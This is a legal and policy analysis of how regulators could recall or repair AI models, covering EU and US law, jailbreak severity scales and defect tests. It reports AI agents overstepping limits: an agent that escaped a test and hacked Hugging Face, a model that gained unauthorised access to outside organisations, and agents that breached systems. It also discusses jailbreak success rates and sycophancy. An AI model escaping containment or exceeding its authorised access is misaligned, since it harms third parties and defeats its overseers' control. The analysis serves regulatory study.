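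According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Models released earlier mostly stay under the old rules, but a later update may bring them under the new ones. If an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the directive treats the modified version as newly released on the day of the change, which also restarts the 10-year limit on claims.

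### Updates that consumers can expect, and changes they can reject

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, the Digital Content Directive, gives consumers rights against the company that sold them an app or online service. It has applied since January 1, 2022. It also covers many services that people get in exchange for their personal data, so a free chatbot can fall under it. The directive does not protect businesses that buy access to a model through an API.

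The seller must provide the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the service at the standard set by the contract and the standard a consumer can reasonably expect. For a subscription, this duty lasts as long as the subscription. A consumer may decline to install an update, but if the seller explained the consequences and gave proper instructions, the consumer cannot hold the seller responsible for a fault the update would have fixed.

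Article 19 limits changes that go beyond this upkeep. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the seller must explain the change clearly, and the consumer must pay nothing extra. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer can cancel without charge within 30 days, unless the seller lets them keep the earlier version at no extra cost.

Suppose a developer replaces the model behind a monthly subscription with one that is cheaper to run and worse at languages. A subscriber who used it to learn Finnish could probably cancel. The developer could avoid this by keeping the old snapshot available, unless that snapshot is defective, because the version the consumer keeps must also be up to standard. A repair that an authority orders would probably count as upkeep, so the developer could make it without relying on Article 19. If the repair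 made the service much worse, subscribers might still argue they were no longer getting what they had paid for.

### Vehicle software

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles and parts that EU vehicle approval law covers. The approval law incorporates UN rules, including Regulation 156 on software updates. In the EU, Regulation 156 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

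The regulation governs how a carmaker updates vehicles but doesn't require any particular update. The carmaker needs a certified management system that records which software each vehicle runs, checks whether an update is compatible, and assesses its effect on safety. Before a wireless update, the carmaker must tell the user its purpose and what it will change. If installation fails, the vehicle must restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.

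The carmaker must also check whether the update affects anything the authorities examined when they approved the vehicle. If it does, the carmaker has to go back to the approval authority before sending it. A new model for a steering system could easily need this step, while a new navigation voice probably would not. The United States doesn't apply Regulation 156, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles, so Tesla could send out its rolling-stop fix without waiting for approval.

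### When an update creates a new product

The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar threshold, called "substantial modification". An update crosses it by changing the product's intended purpose or affecting its compliance with the Act's security requirements. The updated product then counts as new, but the maker has to reassess only the parts that the change affects. For most products the maker does this itself, which is less of a burden than waiting for a regulator.

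Security fixes usually don't count as substantial modifications. The final guidance, as Lewis Silkin quotes it, exempts a security update that neither changes the intended purpose nor adds new risks, "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes". But even a small feature can be a substantial modification. The Commission's March draft gives the example of a "remember me" button that stores login details on the device, which qualifies if the original risk assessment didn't cover stolen login details.

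A security fix can also create a new product in law. In another of the draft's examples, a program encrypts files on the user's own computer, and the maker fixes a flaw by moving all encryption to its own servers. This creates a new product because users who bought a local tool now have to upload their files.

An AI developer could do much the same. For example, the developer of an assistant that runs entirely on a laptop might discover a jailbreak and start sending every request to an online safety classifier. The assistant would be harder to misuse, but private text would now leave the laptop, and the developer would probably have to assess the product again. Running the classifier on the laptop would avoid the problem, if the laptop were powerful enough.

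The rules are much looser for changes to a model hosted by an outside company. Under the draft, even a major change by a third-party cloud provider should not count as a substantial modification of the product that uses the model. The provider could therefore replace the model behind an installed assistant without a new assessment of the assistant, although the assistant's maker might have to revise its own risk assessment and protections. This is convenient for app makers but hard to defend on safety grounds, since the model may determine most of what the assistant does.

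Makers of older products also have a reason to keep their updates modest, because products on the market before December 11, 2027, come under the Act's main duties only if they are substantially modified after that date. The March draft guidance would then have required the whole product to comply. Orrick reads the final guidance as dropping that requirement, which should make large but worthwhile updates less burdensome.

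Makers can avoid some new assessments by planning changes before sale. In an example from the draft, a factory monitoring system is sold with its automatic controls switched off, but the maker has already assessed the risks of switching them on and designed a manual override. Switching them on later therefore does not count as a substantial modification.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a more formal version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan. A maker submits the plan when it applies to sell a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave these plans a basis in law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance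 on plans for AI in December 2024.

A hypothetical hospital monitor uses AI to warn nurses when an adult in intensive care is becoming unstable. Its maker wants to reduce false alarms.

The maker may retrain the model on recordings from more hospitals but must keep the same sensors, kind of patient and purpose.

In the test, the old and new versions both analyse recordings that the maker has never used for training. The recordings include 400 dangerous episodes and long stretches in which nothing went wrong.

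To be accepted, the new version must reduce false alarms by at least 10%. The maker must also show that it detects at least 90% of dangerous episodes, using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to allow for chance in the choice of recordings.

Suppose the new version cuts false alarms by 15% and catches 376 of the 400 episodes, or 94%. The lower end of the interval is about 91%, so the maker can release it. If it had caught 368, or 92%, the lower end would have been about 89%. The maker would then have to keep the old version, even though the measured result was above 90%.

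The maker discovers that the retrained model can often predict an episode of instability 15 minutes before it begins. This might be the model's most valuable ability, but the plan covers only detecting instability, so the maker needs a new FDA submission to market the monitor as a forecasting tool. It would also need one to use the monitor on children or to add a new sensor.

A plan can cover a model in a bedside machine or on a remote server, but only if the product is a medical device. It permits changes without requiring them, and it doesn't set out who pays for them or whether a hospital may refuse them. A separate American law does require makers of internet-connected medical devices to supply security patches. The FDA generally asks for no new application when a change only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. For simple security fixes, American and European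 law therefore resolve the conflict between the duty to update and the need for approval in much the same way.

The method would be harder to use for a general-purpose chatbot, which, unlike the monitor, has no single measure of success. A regulator could still approve some narrow types of change in advance, such as returning to a version that had already passed its tests, or making a safety classifier stricter as long as it didn't block too many harmless requests. Retraining would need much broader tests.

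A behavioural repair like OpenAI's attempt to make GPT-4o less sycophantic would fall outside both the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to update and the exemptions for security fixes, because it doesn't fix a security vulnerability. This causes few problems while general chatbots need no approval before release. If lawmakers introduced such a requirement, they would also have to decide whether developers could repair harmful behaviour before seeking approval.

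## Deciding whether a model has a defect that warrants a recall

The best-known American test of a safety defect comes from a dispute over truck wheels. In the early 1960s General Motors fitted about 200,000 pickups with a three-piece wheel, and some of the wheels later broke. The company blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks with heavy campers. The government replied that the cause didn't matter if enough wheels had failed.

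The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both arguments in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as the Wheels case. It held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes careless use that the maker could reasonably foresee, but not ordinary wear. The maker can defend itself by proving that gross abuse caused the failures. The government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury.

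The court set no number for "significant". It required more than a trivial number of failures and listed three things to weigh: the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and the part's importance to safety. In the Wheels case, 160 owners had reported 436 failures, and a government statistician projected that a fuller survey would have found 1,503. GM had installed 810,000 of the wheels, so the projected figure was about one failure per 540 wheels. The court considered this clearly significant, but it sent the case back for trial because some owners had loaded their trucks far beyond the limit.

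The test applies only to vehicles, but a regulator could borrow it for AI models. One big advantage is that the government can prove a defect from the record of failures alone, without finding an engineering fault. This matters for AI models because developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular bad answer.

### One failure in a million

Because a model's answers vary, a regulator would have to judge it by its failure rate rather than by examining a broken part. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million conversations a day and makes a certain mistake in one conversation per million. That is 500 failures a day, or more than 180,000 a year. The chatbot would have more failures in a day than the 160 truck owners had reported in total, yet its failure rate would be nearly 2,000 times lower than in the Wheels case. It could look defective by the count and very reliable by the rate, so the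 regulator's decision would depend on how much harm each failure does.

| The mistake, made 500 times a day | Likely harm | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the title of a book | Some wasted time | Fix it in an ordinary update |
| Writing code with a security hole | Little if a programmer reviews the code, serious if nobody does | Warn users and correct it soon |
| Giving ten times the safe dose of a medicine | Five people a day take the overdose if one user in 100 follows the advice | Recall, with a correction within hours |
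| Giving working instructions for a biological weapon | Probably none on most days, but one success could kill thousands | Suspend access until a fix works |

Testers would probably miss a failure this rare before release. Even after three million test conversations without a failure, they could be only 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. After release, enough failures would occur to compare versions. Chance alone would usually move a daily total of 500 by only a few dozen, so a rise to 600 would stand out.

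Someone must still find the failures. An automated detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless conversations would produce 50,000 false alarms a day, and the 500 real cases would be hidden among them.

The failure rate in a small group can also be much higher than the average. If all 500 failures occurred in 5,000 conversations with people in a manic episode, the rate in those conversations would be one in ten. In the Wheels opinion, the court noted that a part might be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because police drive differently. A regulator could likewise find a model defective for one use and limit the recall to that use.

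Developers' own safety policies don't settle which defects warrant a recall. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these policies sometimes lack both numerical thresholds and clear authority to decide. Some American proposals would set a damage threshold in law instead.

### Four kinds of fault

A model may behave harmfully in normal use, have safeguards that fail when someone tries to bypass them, have an ability that is dangerous in itself, or act outside its instructions when working as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). The Wheels test suits some of these faults much better than others.

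Harmful behaviour in normal use is the defect most like a broken wheel, and the overdose in the table is an easy example. Sycophancy, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, is harder to judge because a flattering answer may look harmless by itself. The government had a similar problem in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), which concerned cars whose wheels allegedly locked during braking. GM won because the government had only circumstantial evidence of failure, which the court contrasted with the Wheels case, where the record "abounded with broken wheels". A regulator with only complaints about a flattering chatbot might lose too. It could build a stronger case by asking the old and new versions the same questions and counting how often each endorsed a bad decision.

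The exclusion for wear also fits AI models poorly. If doctors lower the recommended dose of a drug after a model's training ends, the model may keep recommending the old one. A chatbot's users can't replace its outdated training the way a driver replaces a worn tyre, so the developer should probably remain responsible.

A clear safeguard failure may create very little risk. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, attackers gained almost nothing from the failure. It would satisfy the first half of the Wheels test but probably not the second.

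Conversely, a dangerous capability poses a risk without any failure. A model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities is doing what security teams want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, points out that defenders need the same skill to patch a weakness as attackers need to exploit it. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends largely on who has access. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but the company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Releasing Mythos 5 to everyone could pose an unreasonable risk even though the partners' use of it did not.

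The size of such a risk is also often uncertain. Researchers tested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on practice networks without active defenders. According to CyberScoop, they concluded that they could not say "for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that evaluators should also consider how attackers would use a model in practice and how much damage they could do. That seems right for a recall decision, but it takes longer than running a test, and an authority may have to act before the assessment is finished.

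Agents can cause harm without any attacker. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) notes that models pursue their goals persistently and resourcefully, often with harmful side effects. According to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*, unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly caused breaches of sensitive computer systems over the internet. Those failures were serious, but the models hadn't been released, so there was nothing to recall. The breaches would matter to a recall only as evidence about released models with similar training.

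Suppose a user tells an agent to free up space on a laptop, and it deletes the only copy of the family photos. The developer could say that the user had authorised the agent to delete files. GM made a similar argument about its load limits in the Wheels case, but its own lawyer had admitted that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Everybody also knows that people give vague instructions, so by the reasoning in that case, an agent needs some margin of safety for them and is defective if it regularly destroys things its users obviously want to keep.

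### Is a jailbreak a defect?

The Wheels case supports treating at least some jailbreaks as defects. Developers know people will try to get past their safeguards, which is why they install safety classifiers. GM had allowed for 15% overloading, and the court thought a trial might show that this was too little. But the court said a wheel would not be defective merely because it collapsed under four times its specified load.

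By analogy, copying a prompt from a public website is foreseeable misuse, but months of work by specialists may be closer to gross abuse. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). DeepSeek could have foreseen this kind of misuse. In FAR.AI's tests, low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

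The analogy is limited because the truck owners were careless, while someone who jailbreaks a model to attack a hospital intends the harm, and mostly other people suffer it. One determined attacker may be enough to cause that harm, so a regulator might reasonably demand a larger margin of safety than the court demanded of GM.

The main argument against treating every jailbreak as a defect that warrants a recall is that every model has some, so developers would have to withdraw every model on the day they released it. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully resistant. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has proved that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. Tests are consistent with this. The industry group MLCommons tested 39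 AI systems and gave 35 of them a lower grade for resisting jailbreaks than for ordinary safety, and none a higher one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of request) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

This is a good argument against a zero-tolerance rule, but not against recalls for jailbreaks in general. Vassilev's proof implies that a successful prompt always exists, but it doesn't establish how hard that prompt is to find or how much damage it could do. Faced with a similar objection, the Wheels court accepted that carmakers need not build parts that never fail, but still held them responsible for parts that fail too often.

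Models differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300. These results cover only that test, and CNAS reports that the UK institute had found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours. Even so, a recall rule can distinguish a safeguard that withstands a paid professional tester from a much weaker one that can be broken for $300.

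### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

On June 30, 2026, as it prepared to bring Fable 5 back after the government's order, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

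A more detailed draft followed within days. In it, Anthropic adds up the scores on the four criteria to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or famous it is.

Reviewers may raise the level set by the total but may not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

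Jailbreaks range from narrow to universal. A narrow one might get a model to look for a single type of software flaw, but only through a long, carefully written conversation that often fails. A universal one might be a short text that anyone can paste in front of almost any request for help with a cyberattack.

| Criterion | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low: weaker models find most of the same flaws | High: the answers speed up even expert attackers |
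| Breadth | Low: one type of flaw | High: most stages of an attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Low: it takes skill and many retries | High: it usually works the first time |
| Discoverability | Low: a researcher reported it privately | High: the text is on public forums |
| Likely level | CJS-0 or CJS-1 | CJS-4 |

The narrow jailbreak calls for a routine fix, while the universal one could justify suspending access until a new classifier is ready. But Anthropic doesn't tie any score to a recall. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. CNAS lists a wider range of responses, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities and cutting off public access, but doesn't tie them to scores either.

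A universal jailbreak can also score zero on the CJS scale. The one that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was broad, easy to use and public, but if the model couldn't help a cyberattacker do anything that existing tools couldn't, the jailbreak's capability gain would be zero, and so would its score. The scale also covers only cyberattacks, so the score wouldn't reflect any help the same jailbreak gave with chemical or biological weapons.

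Other organisations have proposed different scales. CNAS would score a jailbreak on its universality, the danger of what it unlocks, how widely available it is, and its "depth", which is whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long agentic tasks. Depth is a useful addition, because an attacker can do much more with an agent that keeps working for hours than with one answer. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are fairly similar to Anthropic's.

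One criticism of such scales is that they rate a jailbreak without considering where the model is running. The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. It also describes how CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for ordinary software vulnerabilities, for years largely determined how quickly American federal agencies had to patch their systems. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced those rules with a method that doesn't rely on theoretical severity alone. A recall authority would risk repeating the earlier mistake if it acted on a jailbreak score alone.

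Another problem is who scores a defect's severity. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for fixing them. A developer has a reason to give its own product a low severity score. For medical devices, the FDA assigns the recall class. CNAS wants something similar for jailbreaks, with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency reproducing each reported attack and trying it on other companies' models. This would take more staff and computing than a company's own review, but the developer would no longer be judging its own product.

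### Compared with what?

Capability gain depends on what attackers could already do, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it just before then would have had a high capability gain, but one that found it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

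There are three obvious baselines for judging a model's risk: a world without AI models, the developer's previous model, and the rival models still on sale. The choice of baseline can change whether a recall seems warranted. Suppose criminals launch 10,000 cyberattacks a year, and each successful attack costs the victim $1 million. Without AI, 1% of the attacks succeed. With the developer's previous model 1.2% succeed, with the best rival 1.4%, and with the new model 1.5%. The new model therefore adds $50 million a year in losses compared with no AI, $30 million compared with the previous model, and $10 million compared with the best rival.

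| Baseline | Yearly damage at the baseline | Extra damage with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | $100 million | $50 million |
| Previous model | $120 million | $30 million |
| Rival still on sale | $140 million | $10 million |

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses the first baseline. It first estimates how many attackers there would be with little or no use of AI, how often they would attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do. This baseline captures harm that the whole industry causes together, which the other two can miss. It is also the hardest to measure, because attackers already use AI and nobody can observe what they would do today without it.

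The previous model is the natural baseline for judging whether an update is faulty, because the developer can often go back to it. This baseline made sense for GPT-4o, whose earlier version was less sycophantic. But if every version is slightly worse than the last, none of them will look defective, and a developer's first model has no earlier version to compare it with.

The argument for comparing a model with its rivals is that recalling it achieves little if attackers can quickly switch to another. Anthropic relied on this comparison when it showed that weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. The evaluator METR (2025) used similar logic in a sample safety policy for a hypothetical developer, where one security requirement applies only if the model is at least as good as an available open-weight model.

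But the least careful company can then set the standard. If an attacker can break the safeguards on a rival's capable model for $300, that model's abilities are in effect available to everyone, and a jailbreak of a better-protected model will seem less serious. The security firm 0DIN takes almost the opposite approach in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, scoring a technique as more severe if it works on many models, because it puts more products at risk.

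Comparing failure rates avoids some of this difficulty, and it is closer to what the Wheels court meant by comparable parts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the chance that a jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A safeguard that fails four times as often as a competitor's looks more like a defect, regardless of what help an attacker could get elsewhere. FAR.AI takes this idea further with a minimum standard consisting only of defences that leading developers already use, so no company can call the standard impossible to meet.

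The right baseline also depends on the kind of fault. If every chatbot on the market sometimes recommends the same overdose, the advice is just as dangerous to patients, and the authority should order all the developers to correct it. For a dangerous capability, the authority could use the no-model baseline to decide whether the risk is unreasonable, then check whether rival models have the same capability to decide whether recalling one model would reduce that risk. If it wouldn't, the authority would have to act against several companies at once or help secure the systems that attackers are likely to target.

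## Legal powers in force to withdraw or change a model

The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator ask for the recall of a general-purpose AI model. Elsewhere, authorities mostly have to use laws written for other purposes, such as export control, consumer protection and privacy. So far, authorities have stopped more AI products under these laws than under the AI Act.

| Power | Who uses it | Speed | How the company can challenge it | Use up to early December 2026 |
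|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | European Commission | Probably months, or much less in an emergency | EU courts | Requests for information |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Immediate | Appeal inside the department, with little access to the courts | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| US emergency economic powers | President and Commerce Department | Immediate, or after an investigation | Federal courts | Kaspersky's antivirus software |
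| US consumer protection and children's privacy law | Federal Trade Commission | Usually years | Federal courts, unless the company settles | Everalbum, WW, Rite Aid |
| EU data protection law | National authorities | Days | National courts | ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy |
| China's rules on generative AI | Internet regulators | Officials set the deadline | Administrative review or the courts | Suspensions of apps and websites |

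### How the European Commission can act against a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that put them on the EU market. Its AI Office handles most of this enforcement and normally starts by asking for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It sets a separate deadline for each request.

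The AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the servers that host it. Testers can get every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the Commission can make the developer turn off logs that would record the testers' activity.

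The AI Office can then choose to open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Suppose its tests show that a new model gives useful help with attacks on power grids. The developer might offer to install a stricter safety classifier within two weeks and to limit the model's cyber abilities to customers it has vetted. The Commission could make both promises binding and close the case, and the model would stay on sale. It could reopen the case if the developer broke its promises.

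If the developer offers nothing useful, the Commission can use *Article 93* to request that it comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall request doesn't need such an evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still need good evidence, because EU courts require its measures to be proportionate.

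The article lets the Commission enforce only the duties in Articles 53 and 54 by a simple request. These mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models, such as reporting serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but it may need a full evaluation before it can request a specific repair.

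Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission depends on the threat of fines because none of these articles lets it switch off a model itself.

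Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. That delay is reasonable for a dispute about paperwork, but too long if attackers are already using a jailbreak.

The procedural rules also give the Commission a much faster power for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The rules set no waiting period before such an order and no date on which it must end.

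A developer might challenge this power in court. The power appears in rules that the Commission adopted to fill in the details of the Act, but Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. The developer could argue that an order to stop supplying a product is more than a procedural detail. The Commission would presumably reply that its other powers would be worthless if it had to wait months while people got hurt.

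The EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to *Recital 169* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company generally has two months to sue, and suing doesn't suspend the decision unless a judge agrees. A company can probably also challenge a "request" under Article 93, even though it may not look like a decision, because ignoring it can lead to a fine.

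### What it means to recall a "model"

The EU AI Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. Under Article 3, recalling a system means getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market when it is already in the supply chain. Article 93 uses both terms for models, which are legally distinct from systems.

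The simplest solution is to read the definitions as if they covered models. This works for a chatbot whose developer also runs the model, because the developer can comply with either measure by refusing requests from the EU. It works less well when other companies depend on the model. If 200 European companies have built products on it, a recall could disable all of those products, even if the fault affects only a few. Article 93 does not specify whether the developer must cut these customers off at once or may give them time to switch.

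A recall may not reach every downloaded copy of a model's weights. The Act's definition of a recall covers systems "made available to deployers", and people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. Even if the definition extends to models, it may therefore not cover someone running one on a home computer. A withdrawal could still require the developer to take the files off download sites.

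The Commission could avoid much of this confusion by specifying which versions, ways of accessing them and customers each request covers. That would also protect a version the developer has already repaired, which might otherwise count as the same model because it came from the same training run.

The Digital Omnibus amendments to the Act closed part of the gap in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive power over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission can therefore act against both ChatGPT, a system to which the definition of recall clearly applies, and the model underneath it.

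National authorities generally remain responsible for a product built on another company's model, such as a law firm's document assistant. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they also remain responsible for some systems that a company builds on its own model, including those for courts, police, border control and financial institutions. A fault in one of these systems could involve both the Commission, which is responsible for the model, and a national authority, which is responsible for the product.

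The procedure for the AI Office's new cases is unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that on October 12 the Commission published draft rules covering access to evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines, and that it planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from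 stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

The first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents came on September 11, after reports that OpenAI's agents had interfered with outside websites. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He didn't announce a recall or name any model that the Commission was considering. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, judges a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

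In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews.

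*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to back every available measure, up to fines and removal from the market.

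The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine but wouldn't by themselves restrict any model.

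The cases may be hard to win because both incidents happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

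### High-risk systems

The Act has separate recall rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 79 lets a national authority order the same measures, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the provider does nothing, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country, and the provider can go to the national courts.

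These rules have little effect yet. The July amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for most uses, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponement covers Article 20. Article 79 remains in force, but a national authority has few breaches to act on until the duties apply.

### American export controls

The United States has no law that lets an agency recall an AI model because it is unsafe. In June 2026 the government instead issued a directive under export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled the models for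 everyone, so Americans lost access too.

The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export controlled goods, software or technology. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as a "deemed export". The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without a hearing or a published rule. It did this to Nvidia in August 2022, restricting sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China with immediate effect.

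Chips sent abroad are plainly exports, but access to a hosted model is less clearly one. A user abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on a server. In advisory opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department had generally treated remote access to computing as a service, not an export of the software. The government could argue that some answers contain controlled technology, such as code for breaking into a computer, but that argument better supports blocking those answers than blocking the whole model.

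A company has few ways to contest an export order. It can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the 2018 law exempts these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. In court, it is mainly limited to constitutional claims and the argument that the department exceeded its legal authority. Negotiating will often be quicker, which matters if the company is losing customers every day.

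Export controls are fast but poorly suited to repairing a model. They concern who receives a technology, so they wouldn't cover a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice only to Americans. The department could ask for a repair as a condition of a licence, but it couldn't use these controls to order one for American users. The controls also generally exclude published technology, including weights that anyone can download.

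### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 also lets the President block transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. This power could apply to a Chinese developer's chatbot, but it would be much harder to use against an American developer's service to American customers.

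The closest precedent is the US ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In June 2024 the Commerce Department, using rules based on the 1977 Act, banned new American sales from July 20 and software updates from September 29. Customers could legally keep the program, but antivirus software soon becomes ineffective without updates. Shortly before the September deadline, Kaspersky replaced its program on many American customers' computers with another company's product, UltraAV. Some customers complained that they had not agreed to the switch.

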